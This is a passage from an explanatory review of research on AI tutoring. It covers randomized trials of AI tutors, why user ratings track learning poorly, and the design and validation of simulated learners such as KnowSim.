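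The AI slowed pupils down. Among pupils without the mastery rule, those with the AI completed about one fewer question on the first exercise and took 1.6 minutes longer. But after a mistake, pupils with the AI were more likely to get their next attempt right. Under the mastery rule, pupils with the AI scored about 3 points higher a week later on the question that matched the first exercise. That is close to the benefit of practising the exercise at all, though the result is borderline significant and based on one question per pupil. The two groups did equally well on the matching question from the topic they hadn't practised.

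This result only just counts as evidence of retention, and it isn't evidence of transfer because the test questions, though new, were of the same type as those in the exercises. Pupils who had the AI without the mastery rule showed no clear gain a week later.

A longer trial also suggests that the structure around a tutor matters. Adak and colleagues describe a five-month trial in which software adjusted the order and difficulty of practice problems for each high school student. These students did better on a final exam, taken without help, than students who practised in a fixed order. More than 700 students took part, according to AEI's *AI works in education when it makes learning harder not easier*. Since the trial compared two ways of ordering problems, it doesn't show how much the AI tutor itself contributed.

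### The Maryland trial

The most discouraging result comes from the University of Maryland. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues recruited 30 instructors with 2,379 students and randomly chose half of the instructors to add an AI study assistant to their courses in autumn 2025. The assistant ran on GPT-4o and answered questions using the course's materials. The other instructors taught the same or similar courses without it.

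Where instructors taught sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 SD lower with the assistant, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. Across all the courses, the estimated drop was 0.29 SD, a statistically weaker result that was significant at the 10% level but not the usual 5%. The abstract of an earlier version, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, gave only the 0.37 SD figure. Students with access also took part much less in online coursework such as quizzes and discussions, by 0.90 SD in sections of the same course. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to university as for other students.

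Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, argues that the study doesn't support these conclusions. Only about 15% of students with access ever used the assistant, and about 40% of those used it only once. The assistant also wasn't much of a tutor, because it answered questions directly by default, and only two instructors ended the term with the mode that guides students towards an answer. Bartanen would have expected so little use to have no effect.

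If the assistant harmed only the students who used it, they must have lost 0.29/0.15, or about 1.9 SD. That would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 3rd percentile, which isn't credible for a chatbot that many of them opened once. The University of Maryland's own summary, *Fall 2025 AI Research Study*, reports that grades were lower even among students who had access but never used the assistant.

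If the effect is real, it must have reached students some other way. Instructors with the assistant may have changed how they taught, or students may have taken its presence as permission to use other chatbots. Chance is at least as plausible an explanation. The trial had over two thousand students but only 15 instructors on each side, so a few strict markers, or a few instructors who set fewer online quizzes, could produce a large gap. Significance tests are meant to account for this, but they are less reliable with so few instructors. Final grades are also a poor measure of learning when the instructors being compared do their own marking.

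*Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026) quotes the university's provost, Jennifer King Rice, a co-author of the study, as saying "we don't have clear findings from the study", and the university has held off on offering the assistant more widely. That seems right. The trial is weak evidence that the assistant harmed learning, but fairly good evidence that giving students a chatbot isn't enough to get them to use it as a tutor. About 74% of their requests were for information, explanations or solutions, 11% were for practice or help preparing for tests, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on their own work.

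### Why the results differ

| Trial | Comparison | Outcome | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kestin and colleagues | Active-learning class | Test straight after the lesson | Gains roughly doubled |
| OpenAI | Web resources without AI | Two exams | About 15% higher in one, no clear difference in the other |
| Fischer and colleagues | Textbook only | Exam | 0.23 SD higher |
| Oreopoulos and Low | Usual remedial sessions | School mathematics tests over two years | 0.06–0.08 SD higher per year |
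| Oreopoulos and colleagues, with mastery rule | Same software without AI | Practised question a week later | About 3 points higher, borderline |
| Liu, Sweet and colleagues | Same or similar courses without the assistant | Final grades | 0.29–0.37 SD lower, doubtful |

Part of the variation in results comes from what each AI tutor was compared with. An AI tutor should look better against a textbook than against software that already marks answers and shows solutions. Oreopoulos and Low cite a trial in Ghana in which a mathematics tutor on WhatsApp raised scores by 0.36 SD. Pupils there used the tutor in addition to ordinary lessons, while the Tennessee pupils swapped one kind of remedial session for another. But the choice of comparison doesn't explain all of the variation, because Kestin and colleagues found one of the largest effects even though they tested their tutor against one of the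 strongest alternatives.

How students used the AI probably matters more. At Harvard the AI taught the whole lesson, so students had to use it. In Tennessee and Maryland it was an optional addition to the coursework, and most students didn't ask it questions. But more use doesn't guarantee more learning. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of GenAI Tutors on Student Learning* found that an AI tutor made no significant difference to performance in an introductory marketing course, and students who used it more did no better than those who used it less.

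The tests differ too. A quiz on one physics lesson covers exactly what the tutor taught, while a school mathematics test covers much that pupils never practised with Khanmigo. The same amount of learning will therefore look larger on the quiz, so gains in standard deviations aren't comparable between the two tests. A test straight after a lesson also measures knowledge that students will have lost by the following week. Averaging the results in the table would therefore be a mistake, and Adak and colleagues declined to pool the studies in their review.

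### How many studies measure learning

Trials like these are a small part of the research on AI tutors. Adak and colleagues sorted their 88 studies into five levels by the strongest claim about learners that each study's evidence supports. The examples in this table apply those levels to the coaching assistant that helped users work out what a positive medical test meant.

| Level | Evidence | Example | Studies whose highest level this is | Studies at this level or above |
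|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A component or single response works | The assistant's figures are correct | 12 | 88 |
| 2 | The teaching is good | A teacher approves of its hints | 49 | 76 |
| 3 | Learners' behaviour or results on the task | The user finishes the problem with its help | 17 | 27 |
| 4 | Real people learn | The user's score rises between tests taken without help | 9 | 10 |
| 5 | Transfer or delayed retention | The user solves a problem about a new disease a month later | 1 | 1 |

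The number of studies drops most between levels 2 and 3, from 76 to 27. Most researchers stop once they, or another language model, have judged that the tutor teaches well. Stopping at level 3 can also mislead, since NUMI's mastery rule improved pupils' results during practice but not what they knew a week later.

A study's level doesn't measure its quality. A careful study of hints at level 2 may be better than a sloppy trial at level 4, and the Maryland trial shows how much can go wrong even when researchers randomise and wait until the end of term. Adak and colleagues also caution that the low numbers are not failure rates, since some of the studies only set out to estimate what a student knows or to build simulated students.

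Leaving those studies out gives a fairer figure. Of the 62 studies that gave their tutor an explicit teaching strategy, 10 (16%) measured learning in real people. Of the 34 that reported any result for learners or their tasks, the same 10 (29%) did so, and only one tested transfer or delayed retention. Most of this research is in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to mark, so there is even less evidence about what people learn when they ask an assistant about a rental contract or a diagnosis.

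## Studies that measure ratings and understanding together

To find out whether ratings can replace tests, researchers have to collect both from the same people. Lee and colleagues did this in KnowChat, a public collection of 705 conversations between paid participants and AI assistants. In 333 of them, people asked about a professional field that interested them, such as psychology or the visual arts, and then rated the assistant. The other 372 were about competition mathematics problems, and participants took a test before and after.

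In the mathematics sessions, 124 people each worked on three problems with three different assistants. For 67 people, the assistants were a single model with three sets of instructions. The "Socratic" version replied with a question or a short hint, even when the user asked for a full explanation. The "comprehensive" version explained the whole topic, and the "adaptive" version guessed the user's level and taught one step at a time. The other 57 used GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, all with the same brief instructions to act as a tutor.

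After the second test, participants rated three things out of ten: the overall quality of the interaction, how well the explanations fitted their level, and whether the assistant had given them too much information at once. When they gave these ratings, they had just had a chance to find out how much they could do alone.

Even so, those who rated the interaction higher tended to have gained less. The rank correlation (Spearman's rho) between ratings and gains was −0.27 (p = .003). It would be 1 if ranking people by rating and by gain gave the same order, −1 if one order were the reverse of the other, and around 0 if the two were unrelated. A value of −0.27 is a weak relationship with many exceptions, but if ratings and gains were unrelated, a correlation at least this far from zero would occur only about three times in a thousand.

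| Rank correlation with learning gain | Novices (41 people) | Intermediate (35) | Advanced (47) | Everyone (123) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | −0.21 | −0.36* | −0.06 | −0.27* |
| Fit to the user's level | −0.32* | −0.25 | 0.19 | −0.19* |
| Too much information | 0.26 | −0.15 | −0.30* | −0.05 |

Asterisks mark results that are significant at the 5% level.

### Prior knowledge and ceiling effects

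Prior knowledge could explain the negative correlation. People who already know the material have little left to gain, and they may enjoy the conversation more because they can follow it. Advanced participants gained less than novices did and rated the assistants higher, by 1.9 points among people who used the three sets of instructions and 1.2 points among those who used the three models.

Lee and colleagues therefore looked at each level separately. The correlation between overall quality and gain was negative among novices and intermediate participants, who had room to improve, and close to zero among advanced participants, so a ceiling on the advanced group's scores can't be the whole explanation.

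Differences between the three levels seem to explain part of the correlation. Averaging the correlations within each level, weighted by the number of people, gives about −0.19 instead of −0.27. People also differ within a level. A novice who happened to know more about one problem may have found that chat easier and had less to learn from it, so a fairer check would compare people with the same score on the first test.

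The correlation for novices also combines two groups who used different assistants. Novices who used the three sets of instructions gained more on average than those who used the three models (0.12 compared with 0.02) but gave much lower ratings (4.2 compared with 5.8), perhaps because the assistant did not explain everything at once under two of the three sets. These differences between the groups would make the correlation negative even if ratings and gains were unrelated within each group.

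Participants also learned very little. The average gain was about 0.05, or a twentieth of the improvement still possible, which means much of the variation between people must be noise. The data are good evidence that a high rating did not mean someone had learned a lot, but much weaker evidence that people prefer assistants that teach them less.

Reported overload and the overall rating were related to learning in different ways. Advanced participants who felt overloaded gained less, as expected, and Lee and colleagues contrast this with the unexpected result for overall quality. But among novices, more overload went with larger gains, and across all participants overload had almost no relationship with learning. With nine correlations for separate levels, one or two could easily look significant by chance. If overload does differ from the overall rating, it may be because people can report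 how much information they received more accurately than how much it helped them. For a novice, feeling slightly overloaded may also just mean that the assistant had said something new.

### Satisfaction among students

Researchers who build teaching tools often rely on user satisfaction to evaluate them. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (Kobler, Clemson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten recent papers that tested language-model teaching systems on real students. Nine used satisfaction surveys and students' own reports of what they had learned.

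Kobler and colleagues propose using a language model to score students' conversations with AI tutors on, for example, whether a student's message explores an idea or just asks for an answer, and whether the student follows the tutor's hints. They scored a sample of 100 conversations from RECIPE4U, a dataset in which students of English writing rated ChatGPT's replies. Satisfaction did not correlate significantly with any of the scores, and its correlation with exploring ideas was −0.02.

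Kobler and colleagues call the general pattern a "satisfaction-effectiveness inversion", but the correlation was near zero, and an inversion would require a negative one. With a sample of 100, the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.2. The scores also measure how students behave rather than what they learn. One tool in the study quizzed medical science students with past exam questions. Its users had the lowest scores for exploring ideas, although they were using the tool exactly as intended.

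Sungkyunkwan University's *Uncovering Multidimensional Effects of Generative AI on Learning* describes an experiment in South Korea that tested what students had learned. Researchers randomly assigned 88 students to use GPT-4o while reading new material, solving problems or reviewing their answers. Students who used it to solve problems did better on a later test than those who used it only while reading. Because the assignment was random, this difference is probably an effect of when students used the AI.

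The more widely quoted finding is only correlational. Among students who used GPT-4o to solve problems, those who usually relied heavily on AI had lower test scores but felt they had learned more and were more satisfied. Sungkyunkwan University attributes this to uncritical acceptance of the AI's answers. But the researchers did not assign students to rely on AI more or less, and weaker students may rely on it more because they find the work hard. The group was also small, at about 29 people if the researchers divided the students evenly.

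Illingworth (2026) goes further in *You Did Not Learn That With AI*, concluding that the tool causes the false confidence. To show that, the researchers would have had to compare the confidence of similar students with and without GPT-4o, or make some students rely on it more than others.

Ratings are even less informative when nearly everyone gives the same one. Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It*, studied 885 college students who were training as tutors. Some could ask GPT-3.5 for feedback on their answers, and of the 332 who rated this feedback, 94% called it helpful. Yet offering feedback made no significant difference to scores on the test at the end of each lesson. After adjusting for differences between trainees who asked for feedback and those who didn't, Thomas and colleagues found a significant benefit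 of about 0.3 SD in two of the seven lessons. The trainees may well have been right that the feedback helped, but the developers could not have used the 94% approval rate to identify which lessons to fix.

### Why easy explanations feel like learning

People judge whether they understand something partly by how easily they can take it in. Psychologists call this ease *fluency*. Someone who can follow each line of a clear solution to a mathematics problem may conclude that they could have written it. But following a step is easier than thinking of it, and the reader may not know how to start the next problem.

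Kobler and colleagues cite the psychologists Elizabeth and Robert Bjork, who distinguish retrieval strength (how easily a memory comes to mind now) from storage strength (how well someone has learned it). Right after an explanation, retrieval strength is high even if storage strength is low. The Bjorks use the term *desirable difficulties* for ways of practising that feel harder but make learning last, such as trying to recall an answer instead of rereading it. A student who tries to recall five answers and gets two wrong has had useful practice, but may feel that the session went badly because of mistakes that rereading would have avoided.

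This matters for AI assistants because they write fluently whether or not the reader is learning. An assistant that asks questions instead makes users notice what they don't know, and users may blame the assistant for it.

Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues randomly assigned students in introductory physics courses to active classes or to lectures by experienced, highly rated instructors (*Measuring Actual Learning Versus Feeling of Learning*, 2019). Both groups had the same content and handouts. Students in the active classes learned more, but those in the lectures agreed more strongly with statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this lecture". The lecture students also enjoyed the class more and rated the instructor as more effective. The researchers repeated the experiment the following semester and got the same results, according to The Hechinger Report's *College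 students often don't know when they're learning*.

ANU's *Actively engaged students don’t realise how much they’re learning* summarises three possible reasons that Deslauriers and colleagues gave: lectures flow more smoothly than active classes, beginners are poor judges of their own learning, and students may not realise that struggling is part of learning.

The second reason might explain why a later trial found the opposite. In *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, students enjoyed active sessions more than lectures and felt that they had learned more from them. These students already had degrees and a year of medical school, so they may have been better at judging their own learning, although the difference in subject matter could also explain the result. People's feelings about effortful learning therefore vary, and a developer shouldn't assume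 that a tutor with poor ratings must be teaching well.

Ratings can also fail to show a difference in understanding, rather than reverse it. In *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge*, Allen and Baughman (2016) randomly assigned tutorial groups to analyse either data from an experiment they had just taken part in or ready-made data from one they had only heard about. Taking part was associated with more knowledge and confidence, but not with better evaluations or higher satisfaction. Only 39 students completed the questionnaire, so the study could have missed a modest difference in satisfaction.

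How teachers present the effort may matter too. *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* compares ordinary courses. In classes with a lot of group activity, 67.5% of students felt they had learned a great deal, versus 77% in classes with little. The study was observational, but it links the difference partly to how instructors ran the activities. TheScienceBreaker's *Are students learning as much as they think they are?* advises teachers to tell students that struggling is a sign of deep learning. An AI tutor could say the same, although some users would reasonably suspect it of making excuses.

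People who use AI misjudge their own performance as well as their learning. *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which people using ChatGPT scored higher on logical reasoning problems than people working alone but consistently overestimated their scores. Aalto University, which led the study, adds in *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* that people who considered themselves more knowledgeable about AI were more overconfident. Participants were judging themselves rather than the assistant, but someone who overestimates how well they did is likely to overrate the help they had.

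Making people recall what they have read may reduce some of their overconfidence. In a master's thesis, *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Generated Study Tools on Learning and Metacomprehension*, Klopukh compared rereading with two kinds of ChatGPT study guide, one with blanks to fill in and one without. People whose guide had blanks were less overconfident than the other two groups. They also did better on questions that matched the blanks, but overall the guides did not improve test scores compared with rereading.

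### When accuracy and preference rise together

Pleasing users and helping them often go together. *SIMXAI* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two chat systems that answer questions about another AI model, which made predictions from medical data on diabetes. Both systems had the same explanations of that model and differed only in the part that conducted the conversation. The older system, TalkToModel, relied on a fixed grammar and could misunderstand follow-up questions, for example by mistaking what "it" referred to. SimXAI used a language model to conduct the conversation instead.

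Thirty people used both systems in random order and answered multiple-choice questions with the help of each.

| | TalkToModel | SimXAI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 59.0% | 92.1% |
| Messages exchanged per correct answer | 2.70 | 1.32 |
| Minutes spent chatting | 7.4 | 5.8 |
| Rating for helping users reach their goal, out of 5 | 3.10 | 4.37 |
| Share of participants who preferred it | 16.7% | 80.0% |

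Accuracy and preference probably rose together because users could see the older system failing. Someone who asks a follow-up question and gets an answer about something else knows immediately that the system has failed. The raters who approved wrong answers in the experiments by Wen and colleagues had no such obvious sign that the answers were wrong.

Nguyen and colleagues describe the result as a gain in understanding, but they measured task success. Testing users without the system might have shown a smaller gain, or none. The study is still a good reason not to treat high ratings as a warning sign. An assistant that misunderstands requests is hard to use and no better for learning, because this difficulty gives users nothing to practise.

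### What noise does to a correlation

A weak correlation between ratings and learning may also reflect poor measurement. One person gives an 8 where another would give a 6 for the same experience, and a short test depends partly on lucky guesses. The *reliability* of a measure is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between people, so it is 1 for a perfect measure and 0 for pure noise. If the errors in the two measures are unrelated to each other and to what people really learned or felt, then

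observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of ratings × reliability of gains)

Statisticians call this shrinkage *attenuation*. Learning gains are often less reliable than single test scores because they contain the errors of two tests. Suppose that the true correlation is 0.5, and that the reliability is 0.6 for ratings and 0.5 for learning gains. The observed correlation will then be about 0.5 × √(0.6 × 0.5), or 0.27. A developer who saw that figure might dismiss ratings as nearly useless, even though more reliable measures would show a fairly strong relationship.

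The same reasoning weakens the result from RECIPE4U. If the true correlation there could be as high as 0.18 before correcting for noise, it could be as high as 0.33 after correcting with these reliabilities.

But attenuation can't explain why KnowChat's correlation was negative. The square root is never negative, so this noise pulls a correlation towards zero but doesn't by itself reverse its sign. Chance could reverse the sign in a particular sample, but this becomes unlikely with enough people. If the expected correlation were 0.27, only about one in a thousand samples of 123 people would have a negative correlation.

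A third factor can reverse the sign much more easily. Suppose prior knowledge has a correlation of 0.4 with ratings, because knowledgeable people find the conversation easier, and −0.4 with gains, because they have less to learn. If nothing else connects ratings and gains, their correlation will be 0.4 × −0.4, or −0.16. That is close to the average of −0.19 within KnowChat's three levels, although nobody has shown that prior knowledge explains it.

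### Comparing users and comparing assistants

A developer usually needs to know whether the version that gets higher ratings also teaches more. A correlation across users doesn't answer this, because it only shows whether satisfied users learn more than dissatisfied ones. In each of the invented examples below, two people use both versions of an assistant.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
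| **First example** | | |
| Beginner | rating 5, gain 0.4 | rating 4, gain 0.3 |
| Expert | rating 8, gain 0.1 | rating 7, gain 0.0 |
| **Second example** | | |
| Keen student | rating 7, gain 0.5 | rating 8, gain 0.4 |
| Bored student | rating 4, gain 0.2 | rating 5, gain 0.1 |

In the first example, the ordinary correlation between ratings and gains over the four sessions is −0.8, because the expert gives high ratings and has little to learn. Yet both people learn more from A and rate it higher, so a developer who followed the ratings would choose correctly. In the second, the correlation is +0.8, because the keen student likes both A and B more than the other student does and learns more from each. But both students prefer B and learn more from A, so a developer who followed the ratings would choose wrongly.

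Studies that randomly assign people to different assistants are therefore more useful here. In *Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?*, Brender, El-Hamamsy and colleagues (2026) followed 66 graduate students in a robotics course through three programming sessions, with a test before and after each. They compared two tutors that ran on GPT-5. One was a Socratic tutor that answered with questions. The other made students improve unclear or answer-seeking requests, often by suggesting a better wording, and then answered them.

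Students rated the second tutor about half a standard deviation higher for helping them learn, but the tests did not show that they learned more from it. The two groups' gains did not differ significantly in the first two sessions, and in the third the Socratic group gained 0.72 SD more. Some of that difference may be due to chance, because the Socratic group started the session 0.52 SD behind and finished only 0.20 SD ahead, and a group that scores low partly by chance tends to catch up anyway. But even if the two tutors taught equally well, a developer who relied on the ratings would have concluded that the second was clearly better.

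Students' later behaviour also favours the Socratic tutor. Brender and colleagues then gave 52 students an ordinary chatbot for a three-week project. Of the 29 who had used the Socratic tutor, 13 mostly asked questions aimed at understanding, compared with 4 of the 23 who had used the other tutor. Project groups with more students who asked such questions did better in an oral exam than groups with more students who mainly asked for help with errors. However, each group of four received a single score, so the scores don't measure how much any individual understood.

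Universities have faced the same question for decades about whether students learn more from the teachers they rate highly. The most informative studies compare instructors who teach sections of the same course and whose students all take the same exam. Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017) reanalysed the combined results of these studies in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*. Earlier reviews had reported a small to moderate positive correlation, but this came mostly from small studies, while large ones found little or no relationship. The updated analysis found no significant correlation. These studies are closer to a developer's problem than KnowChat's correlation is, because they compare instructors rather than learners. But instructors of the same course may differ less than two AI assistants do, which would make any relationship harder to detect.

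KnowChat could help answer the question for AI assistants, because each participant rated three of them and took tests with all three. Small differences between assistants would be hard to detect, though. In the group of 67, gains had a standard deviation of about 0.35, so if each person's sessions vary independently, two assistants would have to differ by roughly 0.12 to be distinguishable from chance, which is as much as the novices in that group gained on average. Detecting smaller improvements would require many more participants for each pair of versions, and the cost of running so many comparisons with people is one reason Lee and colleagues also built simulated users.

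## Simulated users that keep track of what they know

A simulated user is a program, usually a language model, that plays a person in conversation with the assistant. Simulated users are appealing because they cost less than human participants. In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) spent $5.33 on each mathematics tutoring conversation with a human participant and about 9 cents on each one with a simulated user. The easiest way to make a simulated user is to tell a language model to act as a beginner, but the model can already answer the questions it is supposed to need help with.

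### Why a language model makes a poor beginner

A model asked to play a student who has never learned fractions still knows how to use them. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) call this the competence paradox in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*. In *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students’ Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) found that strong models with no special instructions beat the average student at every grade. Telling the models which grade to imitate changed their scores, but no combination of model and prompt matched real students across both subjects and all grades.

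Simulated beginners also learn too easily. Suppose a child works out 182 − 125 as 63 because they take the smaller digit from the larger in each column. A teacher who explains borrowing might fix this. A teacher who explains something else, or just says "try again", probably won't. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (Do, Sonkar and Sachan, 2026) tested whether seven models respond to feedback like this. Each model played a student who had given a wrong answer, then received feedback on the misconception behind that answer, feedback on a different misconception, or only a statement that the answer was wrong. On arithmetic problems, Llama 3.3 70B switched to the correct answer 91%, 89% and 73% of the time, respectively. Do and colleagues subtract the average of the last two rates from the first, which gives Llama a score of 0.91 − 0.81 = 0.10. A student who changed their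 mind only after the right explanation would score 1.

A tutor that gives useless hints would therefore look almost as good as one that gives excellent ones. The test was a little harsh because the prompt gave the models the wrong answer but not the misconception behind it, so they had little information to work with.

More detailed instructions don't solve the problem. Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, studied simulated pupils whose prompts spelled out what they knew and which mistakes they should make. They collected cases in which a pupil had shown too much knowledge, then recreated them. On the subtraction task, GPT-5.3-chat again showed too much knowledge 62% of the time when it saw only the teacher's last question, and 88% when it also saw the preceding conversation. Part of that rise is due to how the conversations were chosen, since this same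 model had already shown too much knowledge in them. But most of the other models showed a similar pattern, so a short quiz is a poor way to check a simulated pupil before using it. More capable models generally made this error less often, but setting GPT-5.5 to reason for longer made it slightly worse in conversation.

These figures don't show how often slips happen in ordinary use, and newer models may be able to avoid many of them. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) tested whether models playing a character would use information the character couldn't have heard or understood. Open-weight models did so in most of their replies, but most proprietary models did not.

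### How KnowSim works

KnowSim, a simulator by Lee and colleagues, keeps its record of the user's knowledge outside the language model. Language models write the user's messages and judge the assistant's explanations, but fixed rules determine what the user has learned.

For each question, GPT-5.2 first breaks a reference answer into concepts, with a target of 10 to 30, and records which concepts a person must understand before learning others. For one competition problem about a row of lamps, it produced 14 concepts. The last was the final probability, which depended directly on five of the others.

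The simulated user is in one of four states for each concept. The starting mix of states depends on the user's level, and the most basic concepts start in the highest states.

| Share of concepts at the start | Unaware | Struggling | Partial understanding | Knows well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 50% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Intermediate | 10% | 20% | 15% | 55% |
| Advanced | 0% | 10% | 10% | 80% |

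Gemini 3 Flash then writes the user's message in one or two sentences. Its instructions are to use well-known concepts correctly, make realistic mistakes with the ones the user is struggling with, and never bring up the ones the user is unaware of. Users who know more of the surrounding concepts ask more precise questions. Because the prompt has to list the concepts the user is unaware of, knowledge of them can still leak into a message, but only the assistant's teaching can raise the user's state.

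After the assistant replies, Gemini 3 Flash labels each concept as well explained, shallow or not mentioned. A bare definition counts as shallow, but a definition with a worked example counts as well explained. So does a question that leads the user to put the idea into words. Gemini is given the reference answer and must not label a concept well explained if the explanation contains a factual error.

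A good explanation moves a concept up one state. A shallow one can only move it from unaware to struggling. Three rules then limit what the user takes in:

- **Prerequisites.** A concept can reach "knows well" only if the user already knows all its prerequisites well. If the weakest prerequisite is at partial understanding, the concept can go no higher than that, and if it is any lower, the concept stops at struggling.
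- **Overload.** Each concept that comes up adds to the user's load: 1.75 if the user was unaware of it, 1 if struggling, 0.7 if they partly understood it and 0.35 if they knew it well. Concepts that the user tries to reason about add more. The user's capacity is 0.55 times the number of concepts, rounded, with a minimum of 2. When the load L exceeds the capacity C, a good explanation is worth only part of a step, 1 / (1 + ((L − C)/C)²), and the parts add up over later replies.
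- **No forgetting.** States never go down during a conversation.

Conversations end when the user knows 80% of the concepts well, when the user has been stuck or overloaded for five turns, or after 15 turns. Numbering the states from 0 (unaware) to 3 (knows well), the user's knowledge gain is

gain = sum over all concepts of (final state − starting state)

For example, the disease test from earlier involves three concepts, each a prerequisite for the next: how common the disease is, how many people in 1,000 would test positive, and the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease. Suppose the user starts out partially understanding the first (2), struggling with the second (1) and unaware of the third (0). Capacity is 0.55 × 3 = 1.65, which rounds to 2. The user asks for explanations but attempts nothing.

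| | Disease rate | Positives per 1,000 | Chance after a positive | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 1 | 0 | |
| Assistant explains only the third concept, three times | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Assistant explains one concept per reply, in order, over three replies | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Assistant explains all three concepts in each of two replies | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The first assistant makes no progress after its first reply, because the user is still struggling with the second concept. The second assistant never exceeds the user's capacity. The third creates a load of 0.7 + 1 + 1.75 = 3.45, so each explanation counts as 1 / (1 + (1.45/2)²), or about 0.66 of a step. No concept moves up after the first reply, but after the second, each has built up 1.31 steps and moves up by one.

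The third assistant overloads the user but still brings them to the same point one reply sooner, because taking in 0.66 of three explanations adds more knowledge than taking in all of one. Scoring only knowledge gain can therefore favour an assistant that explains everything at once. KnowSim reports overload separately, as the average of load divided by capacity, counting any ratio above 1 as 1. The third assistant scores 1 and the second about 0.58. Another score, delivery calibration, rewards assistants for explaining concepts that the user is ready for and takes in.

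Some of these rules are hard to defend as descriptions of people. Simulated users get no credit for working out a step themselves, which only adds to their cognitive load, even though working things out is one of the better ways to learn. They also remember everything until the end of a long chat, which no person does.

### How well it matches people

Lee and colleagues tested KnowSim on the tasks in KnowChat, their collection of real conversations. For each pair of assistants, they checked whether KnowSim favoured the same one as human participants at the same level. They made this comparison on ratings of quality, fit and overload and, in mathematics, also on gains between tests. They left out pairs where the difference in the human results was negligible.

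KnowSim matched people's judgments in 27 of 37 comparisons in mathematics (73%) and 26 of 35 in questions about professional fields (74%). Guessing would match half. In mathematics, it matched all 13 comparisons for novices but did no better than chance for intermediates. In the professional fields, it matched 83% of the time for novices, 80% for intermediates and 62% for advanced users. Lee and colleagues suggest that novices mostly care about whether they can follow a conversation, which KnowSim tracks, while people who know more also judge it on other things.

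A result this good would be very unlikely by chance (p = .003 in each domain) if the comparisons were independent. They aren't, because the same people supplied all the ratings, and anyone who correctly ranks A above B and B above C will also rank A above C correctly. There is also little evidence about learning itself. KnowSim agreed with 75% of the comparisons of test gains, but the reported percentages imply that there were at most 12 such comparisons.

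KnowSim's lead over simpler simulators is small. The simpler ones can't compute knowledge gain, so they can be compared with KnowSim only on quality ratings by another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. On these ratings, KnowSim agreed with people in 17 of 22 comparisons (77%), a simulator with a written profile and a fixed starting state in 16 (73%), and a model told only the user's level in 15 (68%). KnowSim's main advantage is that it can show why an assistant failed.

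Its simulated users are also more thorough than real people. In the mathematics conversations, simulated users of all kinds engaged with 71–78% of the concepts in the graph, compared with 48–56% for real people, who skipped what didn't interest them.

### Nine assistants, three kinds of user

Lee and colleagues then used KnowSim to compare nine models on 60 questions, with simulated users at each level. Four of the models show the pattern.

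| | Novice gain | Novice overload | Novice quality rating | Advanced gain | Advanced overload | Advanced quality rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | 15.5 | 0.95 | 6.5 | 0.5 | 0.89 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.9 | 0.94 | 5.2 | 0.4 | 0.90 | 7.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3 | 0.88 | 7.8 | 0.6 | 0.88 | 8.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.2 | 0.88 | 8.4 | 0.7 | 0.87 | 8.0 |

The models ranked differently depending on the user's level of expertise, which a single leaderboard would hide. DeepSeek V4 taught novices the most but overloaded them more than almost any other model did, like the assistant in the example that explained everything at once. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked sixth for novices' gain but first for advanced users' gain. By average rank across all four measures, Claude Opus 4.7 was the best model for intermediate users and Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best for advanced ones, while those two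 and Gemini 3.1 Flash tied for first with novices.

The differences among novices are more believable. Advanced users had so little left to learn that their gains ranged only from 0.3 to 0.7, a spread of less than half a step on one concept, and KnowSim's agreement with people was weaker above novice level. The absolute numbers also shouldn't be taken literally. Simulated novices were at around 90% of their capacity with every model, while the real novices in KnowChat rated their overload between 2.7 and 3.9 out of 10 on average, which is labeled slight on the questionnaire.

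Knowing why explanations fail may be more useful to a developer than the ranking. For novices, 65% of the explanations were wasted because the user lacked a prerequisite or was overloaded. For advanced users, 89% covered something they already knew well.

### Comparing simulated learners with real ones

A simulator's users may start with the wrong mistakes, respond to help in the wrong way, or favour the wrong assistant. A simulator that gets one of these right may still get the others wrong.

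Mistakes are the hardest to reproduce. Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, took real online tutoring sessions with middle school students, stopped them before a student's message, and had models write the message instead. When the real student had made an error, GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt made the same error about 2% of the time. Small models trained on other students' messages did so 5–8% of the time. GPT-4.1 reached only 19% even with a summary of how the student behaved in that same session. These figures are not as bad as they sound, because real students are unpredictable and nobody knows how often a student would make the same mistake twice. But the prompted models also gave far too many correct answers, and their style was off, with one model writing "Yes, thanks — I'll enter D" where the student wrote "yes".

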